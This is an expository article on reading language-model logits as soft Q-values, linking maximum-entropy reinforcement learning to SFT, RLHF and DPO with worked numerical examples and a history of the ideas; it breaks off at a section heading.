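# Language-Model Logits as Soft Q-Values: The Link to Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning and Its Meaning for Fine-Tuning

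## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy is then also a softmax, taken over soft Q-values, which measure the reward and bonus still to come after each action. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) is a standard source for this result. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) concluded in *From r to Q* that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. This match in form can be shown in a line of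 algebra, but it is harder to settle how much can be learned from it about a trained model or how to train one, because that depends on what the reward is and where it comes from.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

The probability of a whole response is a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $m$ tokens, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it as

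$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Each factor is a distribution over the entire vocabulary, which for Meta's Llama 3 means about 128,000 tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The color of the sky is", and shrink the vocabulary to three tokens with logits of 2 for "blue", 1 for "grey" and 0 for "green". The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

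$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/\tau)}.$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, and $s$ is the text so far. The sampling temperature $\tau$ divides every logit before the exponential, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the top token, and raising it flattens the distribution.

| Token | Logit | Probability at τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
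|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| grey | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| green | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probability columns unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits but not their overall level, which can be shifted by a different constant for each piece of text the model might continue. This matters when interpreting a single logit on its own.

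### The token-level decision process

A reinforcement learning problem is usually stated as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a transition rule for how an action changes the state, and a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The transition rule is the physics of how fast the room warms up, which the thermostat does not control.

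Text generation fits this description, with a much simpler world. The state $s_t$ is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition only appends the token to the text. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the action "is" in the state "The color of the sky" leads with certainty to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence. Generation ends when the model picks an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Sun and van der Schaar treat a state that contains the end-of-sequence token as absorbing, which means that no further action changes it. Rafailov and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, set all rewards after that point to zero.

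The transitions are therefore deterministic, and the model's designers know them in advance. Since each state contains its full history, only one sequence of tokens leads to it from a given prompt. Zeng and colleagues describe language tasks as tree-shaped for this reason, because texts branch but never merge. Most environments in reinforcement learning have neither known, deterministic transitions nor this tree structure.

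The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, which here is the language model. The return is the sum of rewards $r(s_t, a_t)$ over the episode. Textbooks multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Work on language models nearly always sets $\gamma = 1$. Lambert argues that because the reward scores the response as a whole, there is no principled reason to give some tokens less weight than others. Sun and van der Schaar point out that discounting favors shorter responses. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens has the same return as a correct answer of 300. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end of the 300-token answer would shrink to about a twentieth of its size, and the reward for the longer answer would shrink to practically nothing. Lambert expects discounting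 to become relevant again for agents that call tools and browse the web, because their steps are separate decisions.

The remaining component is the reward, which text generation lacks because a paragraph has no built-in score the way a game has a winner. Sun and van der Schaar therefore call text generation an MDP without a reward function, and most fine-tuning methods use data to make up for the missing reward.

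Given some reward, the ordinary Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy would take. Go back to the sky and suppose that a grader pays 1 for an answer ending in "blue", 0.5 for "grey" and 0 for "green", with the episode over after that token. At temperature 1, the value of "The color of the sky is" comes to 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0.5, or about 0.79. One step earlier, the token "is" earns no reward of its own. Its Q-value is nevertheless 0.79, since that is what the model can expect to collect from there. An agent that always took the best action would collect 1 instead, and its Q-function obeys the Bellman equation

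$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the text after appending $a$. A Q-value, in other words, looks ahead and a reward does not. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps this structure and replaces the hard maximum with a smooth one.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ measures how spread out a distribution $\pi$ is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, the entropy is 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.44 at temperature 0.5. The maximum for three tokens is 1.10.

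Entropy also explains why exponentials appear so often. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) considers all distributions that have the same average values of certain features. By setting a derivative to zero, it shows that the one with the highest entropy is always proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. A softmax has this form, so it is the most random distribution consistent with its feature averages.

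The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measures how much the distribution $p$ differs from $q$. It is zero only when the two are equal, and its value depends on their order. It is 0.16 when $p$ is the temperature-1 column of the table and $q$ is the temperature-0.5 column, and 0.12 when they are swapped.

### Three ways to fine-tune

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Three methods for changing this behavior are relevant here, and they differ mainly in the data they need.

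Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that an expert wrote. Zeng and colleagues give the case of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment; the demonstration is a courteous reply that explains the delay. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

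where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If the expert wrote "blue" after "The color of the sky is", the three-token model pays a loss of 0.41 for that step; if the expert wrote "grey", it pays 1.41. Lambert notes that trainers leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to give answers and not to predict questions. Minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the model's. Reinforcement learning has long known the procedure as behaviour cloning, in which states are inputs and the expert's actions are labels. No reward appears anywhere in it.

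Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, and a judgement of which is better. The student's prompt might come with the courteous reply and a curt one to the effect that professors will have to cope. To get from such pairs to a numerical reward, the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability

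$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 higher than the other is preferred 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 higher is preferred 88 per cent of the time. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(r_i)$ turns it into a softmax over the two scores, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, just as with the softmax over tokens. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to a judge who perceives each score with random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever looks higher. This is a strong assumption about people. Because each response has a single score, the model can't represent a judge who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert claims only that the model is a useful approximation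 that often works well.

RLHF then runs in two stages. A reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, usually a copy of the language model with a single number as its output, learns scores that make the recorded judgements likely under Bradley–Terry. After that the language model generates responses to further prompts, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

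The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The second term keeps the policy close to it, and a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer, because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the recipe, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The KL term also contains an entropy bonus, since $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $\beta H(\pi)$ plus the average of $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under $\pi$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) uses this identity to restate RLHF as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ added to the reward for each token. The theory of soft Q-values therefore applies to standard practice without modification.

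Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the same comparisons and skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the RLHF objective leads to a loss on the policy alone,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

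where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Set beside Bradley–Terry, the formula has $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ standing where the score stood, and this quantity goes by the name of implicit reward. When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round. That weighting seems to matter in practice: when Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the model could degenerate.

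### One action or many

The RLHF and DPO formulas above describe text generation in terms of whole responses, using $r(x,y)$ and $\pi(y\mid x)$, while the MDP describes the same process with a reward for every token.

In the response-level framing, the prompt is the only state, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. This is a contextual bandit problem. No later rewards follow, so the Q-value of a response is its reward. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and no computer can sum over them to normalise a softmax. The token-level framing has 128,000 actions at each step, and the model normalises over those every time it generates a token.

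Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to treat each token as a separate decision. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that it is not, because transitions are deterministic and the learned reward arrives only with the end-of-sequence token. The paper concludes that the problem reduces to a bandit, with no need to model partial responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a bandit learner has no dynamics to explore, which is an advantage, but that it cannot directly use rewards given partway through a response. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) favors the token-level framing, arguing that a policy that maps prompts straight to complete sentences ignores how the model produces them.

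In practice, RLHF mixes the bandit and token-level views. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) call it a contradiction that classical RLHF learns its reward as if the problem were a bandit, then uses PPO to estimate values token by token. Lambert shows how the choice of view affects the training signal, using two responses with rewards of 3 and 1. A bandit-style method subtracts the average reward and assigns +1 to every token of the first response and −1 to every token of the second. A token-level method with a learned value function might instead assign 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 to four successive tokens of the first response.

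Much of the mathematics carries over unchanged. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the DPO loss is the same number in both framings. The KL penalty carries over as well: *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that with $\gamma = 1$, penalising the divergence at each state is equivalent to penalising it over whole responses. For Bradley–Terry one replaces the score of a response with the sum of its token rewards,

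$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_t r(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \sum_t r(s^l_t,a^l_t)\right),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula if the last token carries the whole reward.

Only the token-level framing assigns a value to a single token. A logit belongs to one token in one state, so the claim that logits are Q-values cannot be stated for a bandit whose actions are finished responses. Comparisons between finished responses depend only on each response's total reward. If a judge prefers "is blue" to "looks green", the formula gives the same result whether the reward for "is blue" is assigned to "is", assigned to "blue" or split between them. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) criticizes training in practice on the same grounds, because the labels cover whole sequences and the preference model does not specify which unfinished response is better.

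## Soft Q-functions in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

When an agent maximises reward alone, an optimal policy chooses only actions with the highest Q-value, so it can randomise only when several actions tie. A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it could be optimal in this sense only if every token had the same Q-value. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes the objective so that an optimal policy can spread probability across actions with different Q-values.

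### The objective and its solution

At every step, the agent earns its reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of its policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \beta H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right].$$

The entropy weight $\beta$ sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. At $\beta=1$, an even choice between two tokens counts as much as $\log 2$, or about 0.69, units of reward. Multiplying every reward and $\beta$ by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Entropy at later steps also counts, so a maximum-entropy agent has a reason to reach states where it will have several good options. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* contrasts this with Boltzmann exploration, an older technique that randomises the current choice without considering entropy at later steps.

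To find the best policy, start with a single step. Suppose the response ends after the next token and each token $a$ has a score $Q(a)$. Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi(a)$, so the agent must maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \beta\log\pi(a)]$. Define

$$V = \beta\log\sum_a \exp(Q(a)/\beta), \qquad p(a) = \exp\big((Q(a)-V)/\beta\big).$$

This choice of $V$ makes the probabilities $p(a)$ sum to 1. Rearranging the definition of $p$ gives $Q(a) = V + \beta\log p(a)$, and putting that into the objective gives

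$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,[V + \beta\log p(a) - \beta\log\pi(a)] = V - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

Since $V$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = p$, the best policy is $p$ and the maximum value of the objective is $V$. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, prove a slightly more general version this way. Using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 gives the same policy. The derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ is $Q(a) - \beta\log\pi(a) - \beta + \lambda$, and setting it to zero makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\beta)$. The KL argument also shows that any other policy falls short of $V$ by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $p$.

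Longer responses reduce to this case by working backwards. The last token is a one-step problem, and solving it gives a value $V(s)$ for every text that is one token short of the end. One position earlier, choosing token $a$ earns $r(s,a)$ and leads to a text $s'$ worth $V(s')$, so the score to put into the softmax is the sum of the two. Repeating this back to the prompt gives the soft Bellman equation and the policy that goes with it:

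$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\beta),$$

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big).$$

$V(s')$ is zero once the response has ended. If transitions are random, the equation uses the average of $V(s')$ over possible next states. The only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is that a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum. With $n$ actions, the log-sum-exp is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most $\beta\log n$.

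The soft Q-value of a token counts the reward for that token and all later rewards and entropy bonuses, but not the entropy bonus for the current choice. The state value $V(s)$ does include that bonus, so it equals the average of $Q(s,a)$ under the best policy plus $\beta H(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s))$. The soft advantage is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which by the last equation equals $\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. It is never positive, because probabilities don't exceed 1, and its average under the best policy is $-\beta H(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s))$. An ordinary advantage averages zero under its own policy, so a negative value means the action is worse than average. A negative soft advantage doesn't mean this, since even the best token in a state usually has one.

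### A tree with four responses

As an example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response has exactly two tokens. A grader gives a reward of 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA or BB. The first token has no separate reward, and $\beta=1$.

After A, the two possible last tokens have Q-values of 2 and 0, so $V(A) = \log(e^2+e^0) = 2.127$. After B, both have a Q-value of 1, so $V(B) = \log(e+e) = 1.693$. $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ are also the soft Q-values of A and B as first tokens. The value at the root is therefore $\log(e^{2.127}+e^{1.693}) = 2.627$, and the first token is A with probability $\exp(2.127-2.627) = 0.607$.

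| Response | Reward R | First token × second token | exp(R)/Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.6068 × 0.8808 = 0.534 | 7.389/13.826 = 0.534 |
| AB | 0 | 0.6068 × 0.1192 = 0.072 | 1/13.826 = 0.072 |
| BA | 1 | 0.3932 × 0.5 = 0.197 | 2.718/13.826 = 0.197 |
| BB | 1 | 0.3932 × 0.5 = 0.197 | 2.718/13.826 = 0.197 |

$Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R)$ over the four responses, and its logarithm is the root value, 2.627. The last two columns agree for a general reason. Each step contributes $\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$, and when these terms add up along a response, every intermediate value cancels. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with total reward $R(y)$, what remains is

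$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \exp\big((R(y)-V(x))/\beta\big) = \frac{\exp(R(y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

So a softmax over whole responses breaks up exactly into a softmax at each token. The difficulty of summing over more than $10^{510}$ responses remains in the soft values, since $V(A)$ contains a sum over everything that can follow A.

For an ordinary optimal agent, the Q-value of A is 2 and that of B is 1, the best reward reachable after each. The soft Q-values differ by only 0.43, because after B the agent can choose randomly between the two continuations without losing reward, whereas after A any randomness risks producing the response with zero reward.

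Applying a softmax to the ordinary Q-values gives a different policy. It picks A first with probability 0.731, which makes AA 4.8 times as likely as BA if the second token still follows the softmax over rewards. Under the exponential rule, the ratio would be $e$, about 2.7, because the rewards differ by 1. The sum of reward and entropy is 2.592 for this policy, 2 for always answering AA, and 2.386 for picking among the four responses at random. The soft-optimal policy has a reward of 1.462 and an entropy of 1.164, which add up to the root value apart from rounding.

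### Small and large β

In the same tree, the soft theory approaches ordinary reinforcement learning as the entropy weight falls toward zero and pure randomness as the weight grows.

| β | V(A) | V(B) | V(root) | Probability of A first | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.000 | 1.069 | 2.000 | 0.9999 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 2.127 | 1.693 | 2.627 | 0.607 | 1.462 |
| 10 | 7.981 | 7.931 | 14.888 | 0.501 | 1.050 |

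As $\beta\to 0$, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum, the soft values approach 2 and 1, and the policy's probability of producing AA approaches 1. After B, the two tokens each have probability 1/2 at every $\beta$, and therefore also in the limit, because their rewards are equal.

As $\beta\to\infty$, differences in reward become negligible beside the entropy bonus, and all complete responses become equally likely, though individual tokens need not be. If one token ends the response and another allows 99 possible continuations, the token that ends it gets a probability of 1 per cent. The root value also grows without limit, approaching $\beta$ times the log of the number of responses, plus their average reward. At $\beta=10$, the first term accounts for 13.863 of the root value of 14.888. A plain entropy bonus thus favours long responses because there are more of them, and with a vocabulary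 of 128,000 tokens this effect would be strong.

### From taxi routes to control as inference

Several lines of research led to these equations. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, lists stochastic optimal control and KL-divergence control among the idea's earlier forms. The line that led to soft Q-functions for language models began with an attempt to predict where taxi drivers would go.

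In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer what 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers valued, given features such as road type, speed and turns, from GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving. This problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, has no unique answer, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any route optimal. If the drivers are imperfect, there may also be no sensible reward that makes their routes exactly optimal. The paper chooses the distribution over routes that has the highest entropy among those that match the observed features on average. On a road network with deterministic transitions, this distribution gives each route a probability of $\exp(\text{reward})/Z$. The algorithm computes $Z$ with a backward pass through the network, and later papers call the logarithms of the quantities it stores at each junction soft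 values.

Their main comparison was with a model that applied a softmax to ordinary Q-values at each junction. They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The comparison model assigns equal probability to the two first turns, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Under maximum entropy, each route gets a third, because the turn leading to two routes has a soft value higher by $\log 2$. On 7,403 held-out trips, the average log-probability of the driver's actual route was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the comparison model. The most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven under maximum entropy and 77.3 per cent under the comparison model. The advantage of maximum entropy was therefore clearer in predicting the distribution of routes than in predicting the single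 most likely one.

This approach was less suited to random transitions. When a driver commits to a turn without knowing about the traffic ahead, a model that conditions on the traffic treats the driver as if they knew the future. The 2008 paper avoided this problem by assuming that such randomness had little effect on behavior. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, dropped the assumption and maximized causal entropy, in which each action depends only on what the agent has seen so far. The solution averages value over the possible next states, and they call the functions in the resulting recursions $Q^{\text{soft}}$ and $V^{\text{soft}}$. They note that replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum turns the procedure into value iteration, the standard algorithm for solving a known MDP. They also prove that, among all models consistent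 with the observed feature averages, theirs has the smallest worst-case log loss. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, develops the principle in more detail and extends it to games.

For text, the 2008 and 2010 versions give the same result because appending a token has only one possible outcome. A user's reply or the output of a web search would reintroduce randomness.

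Most earlier methods of this kind could handle only small tables of states and actions, or simple families of policies. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* used neural networks to represent soft Q-functions for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral and sampling from the softmax is hard, so the method trains a second network to produce approximate samples. In simulations, swimming and walking robots explored better, and a policy that had learned many ways of moving was a good starting point for learning a more specific skill. The paper also proves that repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equation converges to the correct soft values under mild conditions. Language models don't need the sampling network, because their vocabulary is finite and they compute the softmax exactly at every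 step.

The cancellation of intermediate values in the tree is the starting point for Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*. Without discounting, their result for any stretch of actions from $s_1$ to $s_t$ is

$$V(s_1) - V(s_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big[r(s_i,a_i) - \beta\log\pi^*(a_i\mid s_i)\big].$$

They call this path consistency, and it holds for bad sequences as well as good ones. In the tree, AB earns no reward, but the negative log-probabilities of its two tokens, 0.500 and 2.127, add up to the root value of 2.627. BA earns a reward of 1, and adding its negative log-probabilities, 0.933 and 0.693, gives the same value up to rounding. Ordinary Q-values lack this property. The root is worth 2 to an agent that always takes the best action, and that value can't be worked out from AB's reward of 0.

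Path consistency lets an algorithm learn from sequences that another policy produced. Nachum and colleagues built an algorithm that minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, and they report that it significantly outperformed strong baselines on several benchmarks. They also prove the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action, both are optimal. This result underlies the later claim that every language model is soft-optimal for some reward. A second version of the algorithm uses a single network, whose outputs serve as Q-values and also define the policy through a softmax. A language model's output layer has the same arrangement.

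Schulman and colleagues studied the relationship between the two main families of training algorithm: Q-learning, which adjusts estimated Q-values towards observed returns, and policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. When $Q = V + \beta\log\pi$ is substituted into the squared error that Q-learning minimises, the gradient becomes the sum of the policy gradient, scaled by $\beta$, and a term that fits $V$ to the return. This equality is exact, provided that the actions come from the current softmax policy. On Atari games, the entropy-regularised versions of both methods did as well as the standard ones or slightly better. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter argument from convex duality, which is rigorous for one-step problems and heuristic beyond them.

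The Schulman paper was motivated by the observation that Q-learning often works well even though the Q-values it learns are, in practice, very inaccurate. The equivalence suggests that this is partly because the updates improve the policy whether or not the Q-values are good estimates of return. If so, good behavior is weak evidence that a network's Q-values are accurate, which is a reason for caution when interpreting logits.

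Levine collected these results in a tutorial and derived them from Bayes' rule. The derivation adds a yes-or-no variable that marks each step as "optimal" with probability $\exp(r(s,a))$, then computes how likely each action is given that every step was optimal. Rewards can't be positive if $\exp(r)$ is to be a probability, so we subtract 2 from every reward in the tree. AA is then optimal with probability 1, AB with probability 0.135, and BA and BB with probability 0.368 each. If the four responses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives AA a probability of $1/(1+0.135+0.368+0.368)$, or 0.534, as before. Soft Q- and V-values are the logarithms of the messages that a standard inference algorithm passes backwards through the sequence.

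With random transitions, this reasoning fails because conditioning on success makes the agent treat luck as something it can count on. For an action with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a state worth 10 and otherwise to one worth 0, the exact inference gives a value of 5.40 at $\beta=1$, though the average is 0.10. Levine corrects this by forbidding the inference to alter the transition probabilities, which restores the average used in causal entropy. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) objects to the framing for a different reason, that reinforcement learning means learning to control a system that is still unknown. It modifies Levine's framework to treat that uncertainty as a statistical problem. The soft Bellman equation still holds for a known reward and known transitions, but the objection matters for an agent that must discover the reward.

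### A reference model in place of entropy

RLHF replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at every step. The problem still has one solution, but the literature defines the corresponding Q-function in two ways. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues add $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to the reward, so the earlier equations apply unchanged. Schulman and colleagues keep the reference model out of the Q-function and use it to weight each token in the softmax. In the table, $z$ is the fine-tuned model's logits and $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's, both at sampling temperature 1.

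| | Folded into the reward | Kept outside |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-value | $Q^{\text{in}} = r + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + V(s')$ | $Q^{\text{out}} = r + V(s')$ |
| Soft value | $V = \beta\log\sum_a \exp(Q^{\text{in}}/\beta)$ | $V = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(Q^{\text{out}}/\beta)$ |
| Best policy | $\pi^* = \exp((Q^{\text{in}}-V)/\beta)$ | $\pi^* = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp((Q^{\text{out}}-V)/\beta)$ |
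| Match with logits, up to an offset $C(s)$ | $Q^{\text{in}} = \beta z + C(s)$ | $Q^{\text{out}} = \beta(z - z_{\mathrm{ref}}) + C(s)$ |

The soft value $V$ is the same in both columns because $Q^{\text{in}}$ and $Q^{\text{out}}$ differ by $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $Q^{\text{in}}$, which includes this reference term, corresponds to the logits themselves, while $Q^{\text{out}}$ corresponds to how much fine-tuning has changed them. Rafailov and colleagues sample at temperature $\beta$ instead of 1, so the factor $\beta$ drops out and their logits equal $Q^{\text{in}}$.

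The choice can reverse the ranking of tokens. In the earlier tree with $\beta=1$, if the reference model starts with A only 20 per cent of the time and picks the second token at random, then $V(A)=1.434$ and $V(B)=1$. These are the first token's $Q^{\text{out}}$ values, so A ranks higher. Adding $\log 0.2$ and $\log 0.8$ gives $Q^{\text{in}}$ values of −0.176 and 0.777, so B ranks higher. The fine-tuned model picks A with probability 0.278, which is more often than the reference model did because A has the higher $Q^{\text{out}}$, but less often than it picks B because B has the higher $Q^{\text{in}}$. Someone who reads values from this model's logits and forgets the reference would wrongly conclude that the grader favours B.

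As $\beta\to\infty$, the policy now approaches the reference model instead of spreading evenly over all responses. As $\beta\to 0$, it concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model gives nonzero probability. A uniform reference model recovers the entropy bonus, minus a constant $\beta\log n$ per token, where $n$ is the vocabulary size. This constant has no effect on the policy if all responses have the same length, but otherwise it cancels the plain bonus's preference for long responses.

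For whole responses, the same steps as in the tree give the optimal policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(R(y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this form follows from the objective rather than from any particular algorithm, so PPO and DPO both target it. A real training run may stop short of this optimum.

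The folded version also suggests an interpretation of the KL penalty. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suppose that the reference model is the soft-optimal policy for some unknown reward, with the same $\beta$. Then $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its soft advantage, and over a whole response these advantages add up to the unknown reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under this assumption, fine-tuning with a KL penalty maximises the sum of the unknown reward and the new one, so the penalty retains the reference model's original objective as well as keeping the model from drifting.

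Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real reference policies may not be optimal and that the right $\beta$ may be unknown. They therefore give $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the entropy bonus separate weights, and they tested this on simulated robots that had to satisfy an extra requirement besides their original task. A four-legged robot earned a combined reward of 5,568 with separate weights, compared with 4,019 under the KL penalty. For a two-legged runner, the reward rose only slightly, from 5,419 to 5,488. For a one-legged hopper, it rose from 3,864 to 4,401, but both methods did worse than the original policy, which scored 5,134 without fine-tuning.

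## What it means to read logits as soft Q-values

Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the KL penalty starts from the supposition that the reference model is soft-optimal for some unknown reward. If any reward will do, this is true of every language model, including one that writes gibberish. If it has to be the reward that the model's trainers had in mind, it may well be false. The statement that logits are soft Q-values is ambiguous in the same way, and can stand for any of three claims:

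1. Logits and soft Q-values enter a softmax in the same way.
2. Every model's logits are the optimal soft Q-values of some reward.
3. A model's logits are the optimal soft Q-values of a reward that someone cares about, such as a grader's scores.

Claim 1 only compares two formulas. Claim 2 is a theorem, but it holds for every model, so it doesn't rule out any behavior. Claim 3 could be false of a particular model, so it needs evidence about that model.

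*Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) moves from the first claim to the third. It writes both the optimal policy and the language model as softmaxes, then concludes that the logits "implicitly approximate the optimal Q-function". The formulas don't support this conclusion, because two softmaxes can have the same form but contain entirely different numbers. Any support must come from the paper's other premise, that the training data show an expert behaving optimally.

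### A reward for any set of logits

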